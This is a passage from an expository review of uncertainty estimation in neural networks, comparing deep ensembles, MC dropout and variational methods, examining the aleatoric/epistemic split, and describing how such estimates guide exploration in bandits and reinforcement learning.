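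The table suggests that this accounts for much of the ensemble's lead. On Energy, the NLL was 0.61 lower than dropout's for the ensemble and 0.38 lower for a single network with a learned variance. On Naval, one network did as well as five. Averaging mattered more on Boston, where the single network was worse than dropout and the ensemble was slightly better. A like-for-like test would have given either the ensemble one tuned noise level or the dropout network a second output for the variance. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues report neither variant.

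In *Neural Network Ensembles and Variational Inference Revisited* (2018), Tomczak, Swaroop and Turner argued that the earlier results came from an ambiguous protocol that changed the model and the inference method at the same time. In their comparison, variational inference outperformed ensembles of neural networks, and an ensemble of variational networks did even better.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues left mean-field variational inference out of the original comparison because dropout and PBP had already beaten it on these datasets. Those earlier variational results came from Graves's 2011 method. So the table could not show that ensembles beat the variational methods available by 2016, such as Bayes by Backprop.

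Other details of the protocol favoured dropout. Gal and Ghahramani searched for the best noise level on validation data, then trained for ten times the usual 40 passes through the data. The five ensemble members had only 40 passes each, or 200 in total, compared with 400 for the dropout network. In Gal and Ghahramani's longer runs, dropout matched the ensemble on Boston, so differences of a few hundredths on these datasets are weak evidence of which method is better.

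A variational Gaussian describes the region around one good setting of the weights. As *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) explains, an ensemble of these approximations is a mixture of Gaussians, which can cover several peaks of the posterior. Shen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this, since their ensemble of variational networks had a better NLL than the ordinary deep ensemble.

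The claim that variational inference beats ensembles has less support. In the same CIFAR-10 test, the deep ensemble had a better NLL than a single network trained with IVON, and a much better NLL than Bayes by Backprop. Tomczak and Swaroop themselves, with two colleagues, later wrote in *Collapsed Variational Bounds for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) that underfitting had led to poor predictions from large variational networks and that the results were very sensitive to the prior. Their criticism of the 2017 protocol looks sound, but it doesn't show that the ranking reverses on larger problems.

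### Images, where the model stays the same

A classifier has no separate noise variance to learn. Ensembles and dropout both use a softmax output, so comparing them on image classification avoids the main problem with the regression table.

On handwritten digits, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used networks with three hidden layers of 200 units, and for MC dropout they added dropout after each layer at a rate of 0.1 (0.5 performed worse). They compared $M$ networks with $M$ dropout passes, so both methods made the same number of predictions per image. The ensembles did better on classification error, NLL and Brier score. They also did better on SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, where both methods used a convolutional network. Training on adversarial examples improved the results on digits at every ensemble size, but on house numbers it helped a single network only slightly and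 larger ensembles even less.

Comparing a deep ensemble with MC dropout at the same number of predictions ignores most of the computing resources they use. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much training and memory as a single network, while MC dropout keeps one set of weights however many passes it makes. Where memory is short, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest training a single smaller model to imitate the ensemble.

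On ImageNet they tested only ensembles, because a comparison with dropout would have taken too much computation:

| Networks | Top-1 error | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Adding a second network gave more than half of the total improvement in negative log-likelihood, and going from five networks to ten added little. Five is therefore a sensible default if training takes a lot of compute.

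Lakshminarayanan and colleagues interpret the falling NLL as a sign of better predictive uncertainty, but part of the fall probably reflects the lower error rate. Averaging probabilities also guarantees an NLL no worse than the members' average. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, if "cat" is correct, the members' average NLL is 0.61 and the ensemble's is 0.51. The guarantee doesn't determine how large the gain will be, and a drop of 0.15 with five networks is substantial, but we can't tell from the table how much of it came from better calibration.

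### Letters given to a digit classifier

The tests on unfamiliar classes bear more directly on the safety argument. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared predictive entropy on digits with predictive entropy on letters from the NotMNIST dataset. On digits, it was low for both methods, as it should be. On letters, the ensemble's entropy rose much faster than MC dropout's as $M$ increased, and MC dropout still assigned nearly all the probability to one digit for some letters.

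They repeated the test with networks trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. MC dropout was again overconfident, and the ensemble was more uncertain. For the ImageNet networks trained only on dogs, uncertainty about other pictures grew with the size of the ensemble, but this test did not include a dropout network for comparison.

In the abstention test on mixed digits and letters, MC dropout's accuracy stayed low even at high confidence thresholds, while the ensemble was considerably more reliable. A system that hands over its uncertain cases and answers the rest would therefore have given more wrong answers with MC dropout than with the ensemble.

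This is good evidence that disagreement among five separately trained networks is more useful than disagreement among repeated passes through one network with a dropout rate of 0.1. It is weaker evidence against dropout in general, because a higher rate would probably have made the passes differ more, and a rate that works well on digits may not be the best one for detecting letters. The results are also limited to plots of entropy and accuracy, with no score for how well a cut-off would separate the digits from the letters.

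An ensemble also provides a measure of how far its members disagree. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added up the KL divergence of each member's prediction $p_m$ from the ensemble's average $p_E$:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_m(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_E(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

The disagreement is zero if all the members make the same prediction, even an uncertain one. The letters with the highest disagreement looked least like digits. The members agreed most on the letter I and some versions of J, which look like a 1. Since all five networks had learned from the same digits, they made the same mistake.

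## What did "epistemic uncertainty" mean in practice?

Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the right model. Nobody can observe this directly, so each experiment on it measured a proxy. Researchers used at least four: the variance of predictions across samples of the weights, the mutual information between the weights and the label, the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the distance from an input to the training data.

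For the same input, one of these quantities can be high while another is low. Suppose every network in an ensemble gives a smudged digit even odds of being a 3 or an 8. The entropy is high, but the variance and the mutual information are both zero. The distance depends on whether the training set contained similar smudges.

### A network that predicts its own noise

Kendall and Gal combined MC dropout with a learned noise level so that one network could estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for every pixel of an image. They tried this on estimating how far away each pixel is and on labelling each pixel with a class such as road or footpath.

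For the depth task, the network outputs a prediction $\hat{y}_i$ and the logarithm of the noise variance, $s_i$, for each pixel $i$. With $D$ pixels, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-s_i}\,(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\,s_i\right]$$

This is the loss used for regression in deep ensembles, written in terms of the log variance to avoid dividing by zero. Kendall and Gal's experiments used a version with absolute errors, which worked better on images. The loss gives less weight to errors in noisy regions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues blamed this for their ensemble's higher average errors, but Kendall and Gal saw it as an advantage, because the network learns to rely less on pixels with unreliable measurements.

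At test time, the network ran 50 times on each input with dropout left on. The variance of the 50 depth predictions is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and the average of the 50 predicted noise variances is the aleatoric part. The total variance is the sum of the two, as in a deep ensemble.

A classifier has no numerical output to which one could add noise, so Kendall and Gal added it to the logits. The network predicts a mean $f$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each logit. Training draws $T$ sets of noisy logits and maximises the log of the average probability that they give to the correct class $c$:

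$$\log\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{softmax}(f+\sigma\epsilon_t)_c,\qquad \epsilon_t\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

This adds little computation, because only the softmax has to be repeated.

The table shows how each addition affected accuracy. CamVid contains street scenes, NYUv2 indoor scenes, and Make3D outdoor depth measurements. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the total area they cover, so higher is better.

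| Model | CamVid IoU | NYUv2 IoU | Make3D relative error | Make3D RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 67.1 | 36.5 | 0.167 | 3.92 |
| With learned noise | 67.4 | 37.1 | 0.149 | 3.93 |
| With MC dropout | 67.2 | 36.7 | 0.162 | 3.87 |
| With both | 67.5 | 37.3 | 0.149 | 4.08 |

Learned noise helped more than MC dropout on three of the four measures. Kendall and Gal concluded that large datasets leave little epistemic uncertainty, so modelling the noise is more useful. However, the gains in labelling are small, and the combined model had the worst RMSE on Make3D. The figures measure accuracy, which can improve even if neither uncertainty estimate measures what its name suggests.

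### More data and unfamiliar scenes

A separate experiment tested whether the names "epistemic" and "aleatoric" fit the two estimates. If they do, the epistemic estimate should fall as the training set grows and rise on unfamiliar images, while the aleatoric estimate should not depend on the size of the training set. Kendall and Gal trained depth networks on a quarter, half or all of Make3D, and labelling networks on the same fractions of CamVid. They then tested each network on images from its own dataset and on the indoor scenes of NYUv2.

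| Training data | Test images | Depth: aleatoric variance | Depth: epistemic variance | Labels: aleatoric entropy | Labels: epistemic logit variance (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | Same dataset | 0.506 | 7.73 | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Half | Same dataset | 0.521 | 4.38 | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| All | Same dataset | 0.485 | 2.78 | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Quarter | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 | 0.247 | 10.9 |
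| All | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

The depth results fit the theory well. With four times as much data, the epistemic variance fell by almost two thirds and the aleatoric variance hardly changed. The network trained on the full dataset had 75% higher epistemic variance on indoor scenes than on that dataset. So the spread of MC dropout's predictions can shrink with more data, though, as Osband objected, this isn't guaranteed.

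Kendall and Gal write that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on images unlike the training set, but in their labelling results the aleatoric entropy of the fully trained network rose from 0.111 to 0.264 on such images. The network learns to predict noise from its training images, so if those are all streets, nothing in training constrains its prediction for a bedroom. High aleatoric uncertainty on an unfamiliar image may therefore be an extrapolation error rather than real noise.

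Kendall and Gal also removed the most uncertain pixels and measured accuracy on the rest. The curves for the two kinds of uncertainty were very similar when each came from a network that modelled only that kind. Kendall and Gal suggest that when a network models only one kind, its estimate of that kind compensates for the missing one. If so, a measure's name does not reliably indicate which kind of uncertainty it captures.

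### Splitting the entropy

Class labels are names, so the variance of a label has no natural meaning, and researchers usually split the entropy instead. Let $p_1, \dots, p_M$ be the predicted distributions of $M$ ensemble members or dropout passes, and let $\bar{p}$ be their average. The average KL divergence of the members from $\bar{p}$ is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar{p})=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k}p_{m,k}\log p_{m,k}-\sum_{k}\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}p_{m,k}\Bigr)\log\bar{p}_k$$

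The first term on the right is minus the average entropy of the members. The bracket in the other term is $\bar{p}_k$, so that term, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the average. Rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar{p})}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The epistemic term is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It equals the disagreement measure that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used for their letters, divided by $M$. Three cases with two members and two classes show how it behaves. The logarithms are base 2, so the values are in bits.

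| Member A | Member B | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 70/30 | 30/70 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The averaged prediction is 50/50 in every row, so the total entropy is always 1 bit. Yet Kendall and Gal use total entropy to summarise a classifier's prediction in their account of epistemic uncertainty. The out-of-distribution tests of deep ensembles also relied mainly on it. A rise in total entropy on unfamiliar inputs is useful for deciding when to abstain, but it doesn't show that the ensemble members disagree.

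*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes the entropy split as arguably the most common entropy-based approach.

### What the split is good for

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) applied both the entropy and the variance splits to Bayesian networks with an extra random input. That input lets the network represent complicated noise, such as an output that follows one curve half the time and another the rest. Fixing the weights and varying only the noise gives the aleatoric part, and the rest of the total uncertainty is epistemic.

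They also showed that mutual information is a natural choice because it equals the expected reduction in the entropy of the posterior over weights from observing the label. It therefore measures how much the model would learn from one more label, which is why researchers use it to choose which examples to label. In a test on a noisy curve with data points spread unevenly, the epistemic part was high where data were scarce, while the total entropy did not identify those regions.

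Another test showed that epistemic uncertainty differs from distance to the data. A simulated agent moved around a square. If it crossed one edge, it jumped back to the opposite edge, but it bounced if it hit that opposite edge. Data were scarcest in one corner, but epistemic uncertainty was highest in another, next to the edge where the jumps happened. The behaviour there is harder to learn and needs more examples, which a measure based only on distance would have missed.

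Depeweg and colleagues then used the variance split to train controllers for industrial systems from recorded data. The controller minimises its expected cost plus a penalty for risk at each time step $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}[C]+\sum_{t}\sqrt{\beta^2 V_t^{\text{epistemic}}+\gamma^2 V_t^{\text{aleatoric}}}$$

$V_t$ is the variance that each source contributes to the cost at step $t$. Raising $\beta$ keeps the controller in situations that the training data covers well, while raising $\gamma$ keeps it away from situations where the cost is more random. On a simulated industrial plant, the best trade-off between cost and the error in the model's cost predictions came with $\gamma = 0$. A simulated wind turbine did best with $\gamma = 7.5$, presumably because turbulence strongly affects its costs. With a single penalty on the total variance, the two sources could not have been weighted differently.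 Measuring risk by the distance to the nearest training data gave a worse trade-off on the industrial plant.

The split also depends on how well one approximates the posterior. Depeweg and colleagues' preferred approximation gave results similar to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on their small problems, but standard variational inference did not.

### Ignorance or conflict?

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) argued that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, whereas epistemic uncertainty should measure ignorance. Suppose a coin has an unknown probability $\theta$ of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about it might treat every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Someone else knows that the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, but not which. The second person knows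 more, but the mutual information is 0.28 bits for the first and 1.00 bits for the second.

The aleatoric part, the average entropy, is also only a guess at the true randomness, made with the same limited knowledge that the epistemic part is supposed to measure. For the person who knows nothing, it is 0.72 bits, although the coin might be perfectly predictable. Wimmer and colleagues therefore doubt that one should add the two parts. If total and epistemic uncertainty share the same scale and both start at their maximum, the aleatoric part must be zero at the start of learning, however random the coin is.

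Similar problems appeared in trained networks. The experiments applied deep ensembles of ten networks and a Laplace approximation to handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using between 1% and 100% of the training data. As the training data increased, the aleatoric estimate should have risen toward its true value. In three of the four combinations of method and dataset, it started high and fell instead. Shrinking the images to as little as 3 × 3 pixels raised the aleatoric estimate, as it should, but the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low even as accuracy collapsed.

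A third experiment trained the Laplace approximation and a deep ensemble on rectangles and tested them on irregular polygons. The Laplace approximation raised almost only its epistemic estimate, while the deep ensemble raised both its epistemic and aleatoric estimates. Total uncertainty behaved fairly sensibly throughout, so these results are mainly evidence against the way it is split into the two parts.

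The coin figures are right for choosing the next label, which Wimmer and colleagues note was the original purpose of the split in a 2011 paper on active learning. If we know the coin always lands the same way, but not which way, one toss reveals which and so provides a full bit of information. If we know nothing about the coin, one toss reveals much less about $\theta$, though later tosses continue to reveal more. Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics but object to the interpretation. Their objection seems right when someone uses mutual information to flag unfamiliar inputs, where the value of one more label doesn't matter.

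Another dispute concerns how much disagreement should count near certainty. If two members give a class probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, their mutual information is 0.03 bits. If they give 0.01 and 0.21, the gap is the same but the mutual information is 0.09. Wimmer and colleagues regard this kind of dependence on location as a flaw. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, regard it as reasonable. They show that with two classes and a lot of data, the mutual information is approximately

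$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p})}{2p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the true probability and $\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p})$ is the variance of the model's estimate of it. If the outcome is nearly certain but the model's predictions vary, they reason, more data could remove most of the uncertainty, so the epistemic part should be high. The two papers are applying different standards here: how spread out the beliefs are, and how much there is to gain from data.

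Gillis and Trappenberg describe a later measure that averages the KL divergence over every pair of members, whereas mutual information compares each member with the average. The pairwise measure responds more strongly to disagreement but has no upper limit. If two members move from 99/1 and 1/99 to 99.99/0.01 and 0.01/99.99, the mutual information rises from 0.92 to almost 1 bit, while the pairwise measure roughly doubles, from 3.2 to 6.6 bits. It also doesn't solve the coin problem, since it is finite for complete ignorance and infinite for the two opposed certainties. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty a modelling convention, since it depends on the chosen model and features.

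### Do the two estimates separate?

Even an imperfect split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty could be useful if the two estimates carried different information. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested whether they did on ImageNet, using 12 methods that produce a distribution over predictions, including MC dropout and deep ensembles. For every method, the rank correlation between the two estimates across test images was between 0.78 and 0.99, so images that scored high on one tended to score high on the other.

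Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet's training data and the networks have learned less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated the unavoidable part at 0.45 or less by correlating the networks' epistemic estimates, computed with a different split, with the disagreement among people who labelled the same images. Many images tie on human disagreement, which limits how high the correlation can go. The true figure might therefore be somewhat higher, but it would have to be much higher to explain a correlation of 0.78.

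They also built a pair of estimates with a correlation of only 0.15, using the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions for aleatoric uncertainty and the Mahalanobis distance for epistemic uncertainty. This distance measures how far an image's internal features lie from the clusters formed by the training classes. It was unrelated to human disagreement and detected distorted photographs better than any of the other methods.

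However, they had tuned the distance on distortions of the same kind and strength, and its advantage disappeared at the next strength up. DDU, another method based on the density of features, was the worst detector, with a score of 0.675, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Distance from the training data can therefore separate the two kinds of uncertainty in a favourable case, but it is not a dependable measure of epistemic uncertainty.

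The detection test is also an imperfect measure of epistemic uncertainty, because blurring a photograph both makes it unfamiliar and removes information, so its aleatoric uncertainty may be higher too. Mucsányi and colleagues mainly tested networks trained to convergence on a large dataset, where little epistemic uncertainty may remain, and they acknowledge that small training sets could give different results. The splits did separate noise from missing data in Depeweg and colleagues' small problems, but that doesn't show they will do so on photographs.

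### What do different random seeds measure?

The members of a deep ensemble differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the data order. Bootstrapping has a statistical rationale, and Jain and Bates proposed one for varying only the seed, based on the frequentist question of how much an estimate would change if one collected the data again.

They started with a version of the bootstrap that gives every training example a random weight, trains a network on the weighted data, and repeats this with new weights. They proved that, as the dataset grows, the mutual information computed from these networks approaches the exact Bayesian value. The mutual information also falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ examples. The proof assumes that the model is correctly specified, that only one setting of its parameters fits best, and that training finds that setting.

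Next, they split the bootstrap estimate into a part caused by changing the data and a part caused by changing the seed. For CIFAR-10, they trained ten networks on each of ten reweighted datasets and compared these with an ordinary ensemble of ten. They did the same for skin lesions and news articles, and used groups of four for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Data part relative to seed part | Deep ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble and seed part |
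|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The uncertainty due to the random seed was about two to five times as large as the uncertainty due to the training data, and a deep ensemble captured most of the seed uncertainty. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles succeed because they measure the larger component of an uncertainty estimate that is correct for large datasets.

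The experiments are informative, but their link to the exact Bayesian value is weak. If training always found the single best setting of the weights, as the proof requires, the seed would make no difference and the seed part would be zero. The seed part, which dominates in practice, therefore exists only because the proof's assumptions fail. Jain and Bates acknowledge that those assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

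Their results also complicate the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data could reduce. They suggest that training a larger ensemble may be a better way to get less uncertain predictions than collecting more data. A larger ensemble makes the averaged prediction depend less on the choice of seeds, but its members would still disagree about as much as before, so the measured mutual information would not fall.

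## Do the uncertainty estimates help an agent explore?

An agent that learns by trial and error collects its own training data, so it can use epistemic uncertainty to decide what to try next. Suppose one slot machine has paid out on 5,000 of 10,000 plays and another on one of two. The estimated payout rate is one half for both, and the next play is equally hard to predict. But the second machine's true rate could easily be 0.8, so it is worth trying again, while the agent would learn almost nothing from more plays on the first. An agent that explored wherever outcomes were noisy would treat the two machines alike.

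Researchers usually score exploration by regret, the reward the best choices would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. They can compute regret without observing epistemic uncertainty, but it also depends on the network's accuracy and on how the agent uses the uncertainty estimates.

### Thompson sampling

A simple way to explore is ε-greedy, which picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated reward. It ignores how uncertain each estimate is. In Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, the agent draws one set of weights from the posterior at each step, takes the action that is best under those weights, and updates the posterior with the result. The agent therefore picks each action with a probability equal to the posterior probability that the action is the best one.

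Suppose one machine is known to pay 0.5 on average, and the posterior for another is a Gaussian with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2. A draw from this posterior exceeds 0.5 about 31% of the time, so the agent plays the second machine that often. If more plays reduce the standard deviation to 0.05 and leave the mean at 0.4, the share falls to about 2%. But if the standard deviation stayed at 0.2, the agent would keep playing the worse machine about 31% of the time.

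Blundell and colleagues tested Bayes by Backprop with Thompson sampling on a dataset of mushrooms. At each step, the agent receives a description of a mushroom and either eats it or leaves it. Eating an edible mushroom gives a reward of 5, eating a poisonous one gives −35 or 5 with equal probability (−15 on average), and leaving a mushroom gives 0. This is a contextual bandit, a problem in which each choice earns an immediate reward and doesn't affect the next situation.

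Blundell and colleagues compared this agent with three ε-greedy agents. The one with ε = 0 ate nothing for about 1,000 steps, then suddenly started. The one with ε = 5% explored too much. If half of the mushrooms are poisonous, random choices at that rate reduce the expected reward by about 0.25 per mushroom, however much the network has learned. The Bayes by Backprop agent tried both eating and not eating from the start and soon made almost no mistakes. The researchers had warned that variational methods underestimate uncertainty and might explore too little, but saw no sign of this in the five runs they averaged.

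Gal and Ghahramani's agent moved around a simulated flat world where red circles gave rewards and green circles gave penalties. It made one pass through its network with dropout on and took the best action according to that pass, which is a form of Thompson sampling. After an initial period of random moves, its average reward passed 1 within 25 batches of training, while an ε-greedy agent took 175, but it seemed to stop improving after about 1,000 batches. Gal and Ghahramani explained that it was still sampling random moves, while the ε-greedy agent by then only used what it had learned.

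Osband had objected that the spread of dropout's predictions does not shrink with more data, which would explain this plateau. The ε-greedy agent also trained without dropout, so some of the early speed-up may have come from better training instead of better exploration.

### Following one network for a whole episode

In many tasks, an agent has to take several unrewarding steps before it reaches anything informative. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) use the term "deep exploration" for planning that takes this into account. They started from the deep Q-network (DQN), which had learned to play Atari games. For each action $a$ in a state $s$, the DQN estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking that action and acting well afterwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$.

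Bootstrapped DQN splits the network after its shared layers into $K$ heads, each with its own random starting weights and its own estimate $Q_k$. A mask of zeros and ones determines which heads train on which experience, to imitate bootstrap resampling. For each episode, the agent picks one head at random and always takes the action that head rates highest.

Suppose an informative state lies ten steps to the right, and half of the heads assign "right" a higher value than "left" at every step. An agent that keeps one head for a whole episode reaches the state in half of its episodes, while one that draws a new head at every step goes right ten times in a row only once in 1,024 attempts.

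Each head also trains towards its own target, which is the reward $r$ plus the value of the next state $s'$ according to an older copy of the same head:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s', a')$$

In 2018 Osband and colleagues gave a reason for keeping the targets separate. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2 without a reward or discount, and the value $Y$ of state 2 is uncertain. State 1 should be equally uncertain. If one fits a distribution for its value $X$ by squared error, with $X$ independent of $Y$, the expected loss is

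$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(X-Y)^2\bigr] = (\mu_X - \mu_Y)^2 + \sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2$$

This is lowest when $\sigma_X = 0$, so none of the uncertainty about state 2 carries back to state 1. The KL term in a variational objective would keep $\sigma_X$ above zero, but $\sigma_X$ would still not depend on $\sigma_Y$. With separate heads, a high value for state 2 in one head also raises that head's value for state 1.

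The 2016 experiments used chains of $N$ states with a small reward at the near end and a much larger one at the far end. Without deep exploration, an agent needs at least $99 + 2^{N-11}$ episodes on average to learn the best policy, which is 611 for a chain of 20 and more than 500,000 for a chain of 30. Osband and colleagues allowed 2,000 episodes, and only bootstrapped DQN succeeded on long chains. The same architecture failed when the agent drew a new head at every step or followed the heads' majority vote, so useful disagreement between the heads was not enough without a suitable way to act on it.

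On 49 Atari games, bootstrapped DQN reached human performance 30% faster than DQN on average, with less than 20% more computing time. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, it found the first key after 20 million frames, while DQN had found no reward after 200 million. But it didn't properly learn from finding the key. Its final scores were also higher than DQN's on most games, though this may not be due to exploration. During evaluation, the heads voted on each action, and the vote often did better than any single head.

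On Atari, results were similar whatever share of the data the bootstrap gave each head, so Osband and colleagues gave every head all of it. The heads then started out different because of their random initial weights, as in a deep ensemble. The researchers warned that this would not work in every situation.

### When no reward has appeared yet

A plain ensemble can fail to help an agent explore if the agent has never received a reward. Every member can fit the data by predicting zero everywhere, and training each member on a different resample of the data doesn't help because every resample also contains only zeros. The members then agree, so the ensemble gives the agent no reason to visit a new state.

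The remedy that Osband and colleagues proposed in 2018 is a randomized prior function. Each member $k$ becomes the sum of a trainable network $f_k$ and a random network $p_k$ whose weights never change:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + p_k(s,a)$$

Training adjusts $f_k$ until the sum $f_k + p_k$ fits the data. If $p_k$ outputs 0.7 in a visited state whose true value is zero, $f_k$ learns to output −0.7 there. In an unvisited state, $p_k$ might output 1.2 and $f_k$ only −0.5, which leaves a value of 0.7. Each member has a different random network $p_k$, so the members' values for the unvisited state differ. When the agent follows a member that gives this state a high value, it goes there and collects data.

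For linear models with Gaussian noise, this procedure gives exact samples from the posterior if one also adds noise to the training targets. One draws weights $\tilde\theta$ from the prior and noisy targets $\tilde y_i$ around the observed $y_i$, then computes

$$\tilde\theta + \arg\min_\theta \left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(\tilde y_i - x_i^\top(\tilde\theta + \theta)\bigr)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\|\theta\|^2\right]$$

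where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\lambda$ the prior variance. In the one-weight example used earlier for dropout, the result is $(\tilde\theta + \sum_i \tilde y_i)/(n+1)$. Its variance is $1/(n+1)$, which matches the exact posterior and, unlike dropout's, shrinks as data accumulate.

The guarantee has little bearing on deep networks. It also covers a variant that pulls each member's weights towards a random draw from the prior instead of using a separate prior network. Osband and colleagues tested both methods on a harder chain problem, in which each step to the right carries a small penalty and only the policy that always goes right gets a positive total reward. The variant did little or no better than a plain ensemble, and dropout performed poorly. With prior functions, the learning time grew roughly as $N^3$ up to the largest size tested, $N = 60$, while an agent without deep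 exploration needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes.

In another task, the agent had to swing up a pole that hung from a cart and then balance it. It was penalised for moving the cart and rewarded only when the pole was upright and centred. The ensemble with prior functions learned to do this, whereas a plain ensemble, an ε-greedy DQN and a leading control algorithm never earned a positive total reward. Prior functions were also critical on Montezuma's Revenge, though this result comes from only three runs. Osband and colleagues designed or chose these tasks because random actions almost never earn a reward in them, so the results show that prior functions can be essential but not how often they are.

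### A comparison on bandits

*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) compared many approximate posteriors by using each for Thompson sampling on the same contextual bandits. Most of the bandits were built from real datasets, and all the neural methods used two hidden layers of 100 units. The table shows average regret over 50 runs, as a percentage of the regret from random choices, for versions with hand-chosen settings. The average rank compares about 50 variants across more datasets than the five shown, and a lower rank is better.

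| Method | Average rank | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Financial | Jester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy network | 28.7 | 6.68 | 2.85 | 27.74 | 12.73 | 69.93 |
| ε-greedy network | 23.6 | 4.97 | 2.13 | 27.42 | 12.36 | 69.65 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 39.8 | 3.57 | 12.61 | 58.19 | 22.55 | 71.43 |
| Dropout | 30.5 | 5.57 | 2.35 | 30.65 | 17.55 | 66.24 |
| Bootstrapped networks | 22.4 | 5.60 | 0.65 | 26.23 | 9.21 | 73.38 |
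| Neural Linear | 22.0 | 2.22 | 0.91 | 29.91 | 11.44 | 75.43 |
| Bayesian linear regression | 13.9 | 2.37 | 7.34 | 34.00 | 5.66 | 61.87 |

No method did best on every problem. Exact Bayesian linear regression, which doesn't use a neural network, had the best average rank, although it did much worse than the bootstrap on Statlog and Covertype. Neural Linear applies the same regression to the last hidden layer of a trained network. Dropout and Bayes by Backprop ranked below ε-greedy in this comparison, but the results depend on tuning. Dropout's rank improved to 20.3 with settings optimised on the mushroom data.

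As in the 2015 experiment, Bayes by Backprop beat the greedy networks on the mushroom data, but it did badly on most other datasets. To find out why, Riquelme and colleagues used a linear model, for which the best mean-field solution has a formula. Bayes by Backprop improved with more training per decision but never matched that solution. The gap due to incomplete training was much larger than the gap between the mean-field solution and the exact posterior, so slow convergence seems to have done more harm than the independence assumption. Blundell and colleagues had trained on 64 batches after every mushroom, whereas the default in the comparison was 20 or 100 batches after every 20 decisions.

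A poor approximation early on can also affect which data the agent collects. If the agent keeps choosing one mediocre action, the approximate and exact posteriors may come to agree about that action and stay near the prior for all the others. They would then look similar even though the regret is already very high. Conversely, in one linear problem the mean-field approximation had lower regret than the exact posterior, so low regret doesn't prove that an approximation is accurate.

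Riquelme and colleagues also built an artificial problem, the wheel bandit, in which they could control how much exploration was needed. Each context is a random point in a disc of radius 1. One action always gives a reward of about 1.2, and the other four usually give about 1.0. Outside an inner circle of radius $\delta$, however, one of those four gives about 50, and which one depends on the quadrant. With $\delta = 0.95$, only about 10% of the points lie outside the inner circle, so an agent can easily settle on the action that always gives about 1.2.

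Neural Linear had nearly ten times less regret on this problem than the greedy networks, the bootstrapped networks or dropout. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that the bootstrapped networks mostly agreed with each other because large rewards were so rare, and that the agent got stuck on the safe action. If so, randomized prior functions address a similar failure, but the comparison did not include them.

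### Predicting several outcomes together

The usual scores evaluate one prediction at a time. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) argue that this is the wrong way to test a model that will be used to make decisions. In their example, a network labels a drawing "rabbit" or "duck" with probability 1/2 each. If people are evenly divided, two people's labels for the drawing are independent, and each of the four possible pairs has probability 1/4. If everyone would give the same label but the network has not learned which, "rabbit, rabbit" and "duck, duck" each have probability 1/2.

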